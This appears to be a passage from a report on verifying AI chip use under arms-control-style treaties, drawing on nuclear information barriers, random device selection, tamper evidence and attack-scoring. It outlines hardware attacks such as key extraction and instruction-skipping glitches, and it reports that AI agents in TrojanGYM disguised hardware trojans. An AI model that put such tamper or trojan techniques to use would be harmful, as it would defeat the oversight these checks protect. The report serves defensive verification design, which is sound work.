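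The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) gives an example of requirements written for AI chips. Under its guidance, buyers should write a root of trust, attestation, encrypted links between chips and tamper protection into their purchase contracts before tapeout, when the designers send the finished design to the factory. A treaty should set its requirements by then too, because circuits can't be added to a finished chip. But SL5 is written for operators who want the defences to work, and a treaty version would have to assume that the operator wants them to fail. It would also have to include tests of the meter's accuracy and an estimate of the cost of attacking thousands of chips.

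### Equipment that neither side trusts

Nuclear arms inspectors face a similar problem when they may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Radiation measurements can do this, but the detailed readings would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. This device analyses the readings and shows only whether the object passed, for instance with a green or red light.

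The host worries that the device will leak secrets, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser explains that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

The host checks that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal more than the parties agreed. Specialists call this certification, which is unrelated to a FIPS certificate. The inspecting side checks that the readings are true, which is called authentication. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both to whether the equipment does everything the parties agreed and nothing else.

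Brotz would check the hardware step by step. Reviewers compare the circuit diagram with the agreed requirements, the layout with the diagram, and the finished board with the layout. Each output that passes becomes the reference for the next comparison. If reviewers already have a trusted copy, such as previously checked firmware, they can compare the two bit by bit. Otherwise they have to judge whether two different descriptions do the same thing, which is less certain. Brotz suggests measuring how often each method accepts a faithful version and how often it catches an altered one. Both rates matter in a long chain. If each of five comparisons accepted 98% of faithful versions, the chain would reject about one faithful design in ten.

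Even with a good design, each side wants to be the last to have the device to itself. Both cannot be. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, describe a way around this:

1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home, while the rest go into storage under joint seal.
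4. The inspectors examine their copy however they like.
5. Both sides test the chosen device on site and then use it.

The inspectors never get to take apart the device that measured the warhead, so the host's secrets stay safe. Suppose there are n copies, the host has doctored k of them, and the inspectors take one home. The chance that they use a doctored copy and examine an honest one is

(k/n) × (n − k)/(n − 1)

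With ten copies, the host does best by doctoring five, which gives it about a 28% chance of cheating successfully. If the inspectors take three copies home, its best chance falls to about 13%. Both figures hold only if an examination always exposes a doctored copy and nobody can swap copies after the draw. Someone therefore has to guard every copy throughout, and MacArthur and colleagues warn that the process can be cumbersome and expensive.

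### A processor from the 1970s

For *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) built an information barrier from an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed the chip's entire circuit from photographs.

The device records gamma rays from an object and compares them with a template from a trusted reference object. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy ranges and calculates

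χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in range i and Tᵢ is the template's count. A small total means the two objects match. Kütt and Glaser tested the device with weak laboratory sources in place of warheads. They made 150 measurements of a source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a faint extra one added. The totals clearly separated the two. A measurement would take two or three minutes in an inspection.

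Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a processor as old as the 6502. It has too little capacity to hide much, and nobody in the 1970s could have planted a backdoor for a device that did not yet exist. The inspectors still need to know that the chip is an original 6502, since a modern copy could contain hidden circuits. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-raying the chip or proving where it came from. The custom cards that feed data to the computer would need checking too.

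*An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) describes thirty years of research on the problem, and Kütt and Glaser write that this research has not produced a widely accepted information barrier. Weak demand may be part of the reason, because no treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm warheads in this way. The record is still discouraging for AI chips, because a verification block on a chip is far more complex than a box that compares 12 numbers.

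### What carries over to AI chips

Random selection also works well for AI chips, because factories make so many that inspectors can take hundreds for examination without much affecting the supply. However, a host state keeps its chips for years and is always the last party to have sole custody of them, whereas a warhead-measuring device can stay under joint seal until both sides gather for a short inspection. Inspectors would therefore have to repeat the selection throughout the chips' working lives.

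Joint design also applies here, and Aarne and Petrie think it matters most for the enclosure, because physical defences are harder to check afterwards than software or a chip's logic. If two blocs of countries could not work together, each could design the enclosures for the other's chips and would have good reason to make them strong. Another option is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, though this would be awkward because the chips need so much cooling.

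Very old processors are mostly unsuitable. The 6502 in the Apple IIe runs at about one million cycles a second. Petrie and Aarne give the speed of the H100's link to the wider network as 128 gigabytes a second, about 128,000 times what the 6502 could read even at one byte per cycle. The 6502 could add up totals from other meters, but then both sides would have to trust those meters. A host state could also easily probe and edit the chip's large features.

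A simple design is more useful than an old one. One of Petrie's security blocks has about 40,000 transistors, roughly nine times as many as the 6502, and a team from each side could realistically study the whole design. The finished block would still be hard to inspect because the transistors on a modern chip are very small.

MacArthur and colleagues also ask for "no secret keys", which a verification block cannot satisfy because it needs a private key to sign its reports. The nearest equivalent is a key that the chip generates itself and that neither side learns, but the host still has the chip that contains it. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) avoids keys and trusted electronics by using passive materials that produce trustworthy data themselves. Such materials might make good seals, but they could not count a chip's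 operations.

### Checks that do not depend on the chip

Baker and colleagues argue that verification should not rest on AI chips alone. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record and attest to what the chips ran | Suppliers that one side does not trust |
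| Network taps | Copy traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs new devices and ways to analyse the traffic |
| Power and other analogue sensors | Check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs secure sensors and a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
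| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Search for hidden activity | Other countries may not be able to check the findings |

With the sensors, inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on a cluster that both sides trusted, to check that the host had described it honestly. They would then compare the total declared work with what the data centre could have done, given its power use. A large unexplained difference might be a secret training run.

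Taps and sensors would also need protection from the host. But a data centre would need fewer of them than it has AI chips, and most would give off much less heat, so existing enclosures and certificates would probably suit them better than they suit the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking. The device is only a schematic design so far.

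Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise that inspectors with physical access can often do without advanced technology. They could count chips and put up cameras right away. They could also limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could send out text answers but not the much larger updates that training requires. This limit does not depend on trusting the chips. It may become less effective, though, because research cited by Ansari suggests that large-scale training can now manage with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips.

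Several layers help more if they fail independently. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a secret training run, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. If a single trick defeated both the taps and the sensors, those two would count as one layer, and the chance would fall to 75%. Whistleblowers and foreign intelligence are valuable because tampering with a chip does not stop them. They are also available now, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

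### Tampering that inspectors can detect

Ansari argues that the right standard for a treaty is tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors keep accounts, visit sites and use surveillance so that a state that diverts nuclear material risks discovery, although diversion remains possible. AI chips are harder to track in one respect, because border guards can't detect them with a radiation monitor.

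FIPS 140-3 is poorly suited to this purpose because its higher levels mainly add stronger barriers and key erasure. A treaty that only checks past use might do better with an enclosure that never erases anything but that experts cannot open and reclose undetected. No FIPS level measures how well an enclosure meets that standard. To measure it, a treaty laboratory could have skilled teams open and reclose some enclosures, mix these with untouched ones, and record how often inspectors could tell which were which. The results would give an estimate of q, the chance that inspecting a tampered chip reveals the tampering.

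The laboratory's teams would probably have less time and money than a state, so the true value of q could be lower. But if the teams could fool the inspectors half the time, negotiators would know not to rely on the enclosure.

### Would AI lower the scores?

ENISA's points reflect how much time and skill people need for an attack. AI tools could reduce both.

Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker uses statistics to extract an encryption key from a secure chip.

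| Factor | Points for developing the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 (under a month) | 3 (under a day) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the design | 6 (critical) | 0 (public) |
| Samples | 0 (under 10) | 0 (under 10) |
| Equipment | 3 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26, a "moderate" rating. If an AI assistant let a merely competent engineer develop it in under a week, the score would fall by four points to 22. If AI also made it practical to work out the closely guarded design from a chip bought in a shop, the score would fall by another six points to 16. The equipment points would stay the same, because the attacker would still have to measure a real chip.

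A much smaller change could cause a product close to the pass mark to fail. The improved laser-resistant design in the last section scored 32. If AI tools cut the time to develop the attack from three months to three weeks, the score would fall to 30, one point too low for AVA_VAN.5. The thresholds GlobalPlatform listed in May 2026 did not account for such tools.

These are calculations, not measurements. The most relevant evidence from 2026 is Knechtel and colleagues' report that TrojanGYM's AI agents succeeded at disguising hardware trojans. The agents worked on design files, so their success is poor evidence of how much AI would help someone position a laser or cut through an enclosure, where damaged chips and slow machines can delay even an expert. Evaluators can also use the same tools, and if they find an attack before the product goes on sale, the designer can fix the weakness.

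AI could also help defenders by writing machine-checked proofs, which are mathematical arguments that a small, well-understood program verifies line by line. Designers could use such a proof to show that a block's logic never increases its allowance without a valid licence. AI systems can now write many of these proofs, and they suit a treaty unusually well because each side could run its own checker instead of trusting the AI that wrote them. Both sides would still have to agree that the proof established the right property and that the finished chip matched the design.

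A proof also depends on its assumptions. An ordinary proof about software assumes that the processor carries out every instruction, but a voltage glitch can make it skip one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest verifying how software behaves under attack, so designers might prove that no single skipped instruction lets a false licence through, but an attacker might then skip two. Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences much less suitable for formal proof. Proofs should therefore help most against sabotaged or carelessly designed logic, and much less against a host state that drills into the enclosure.
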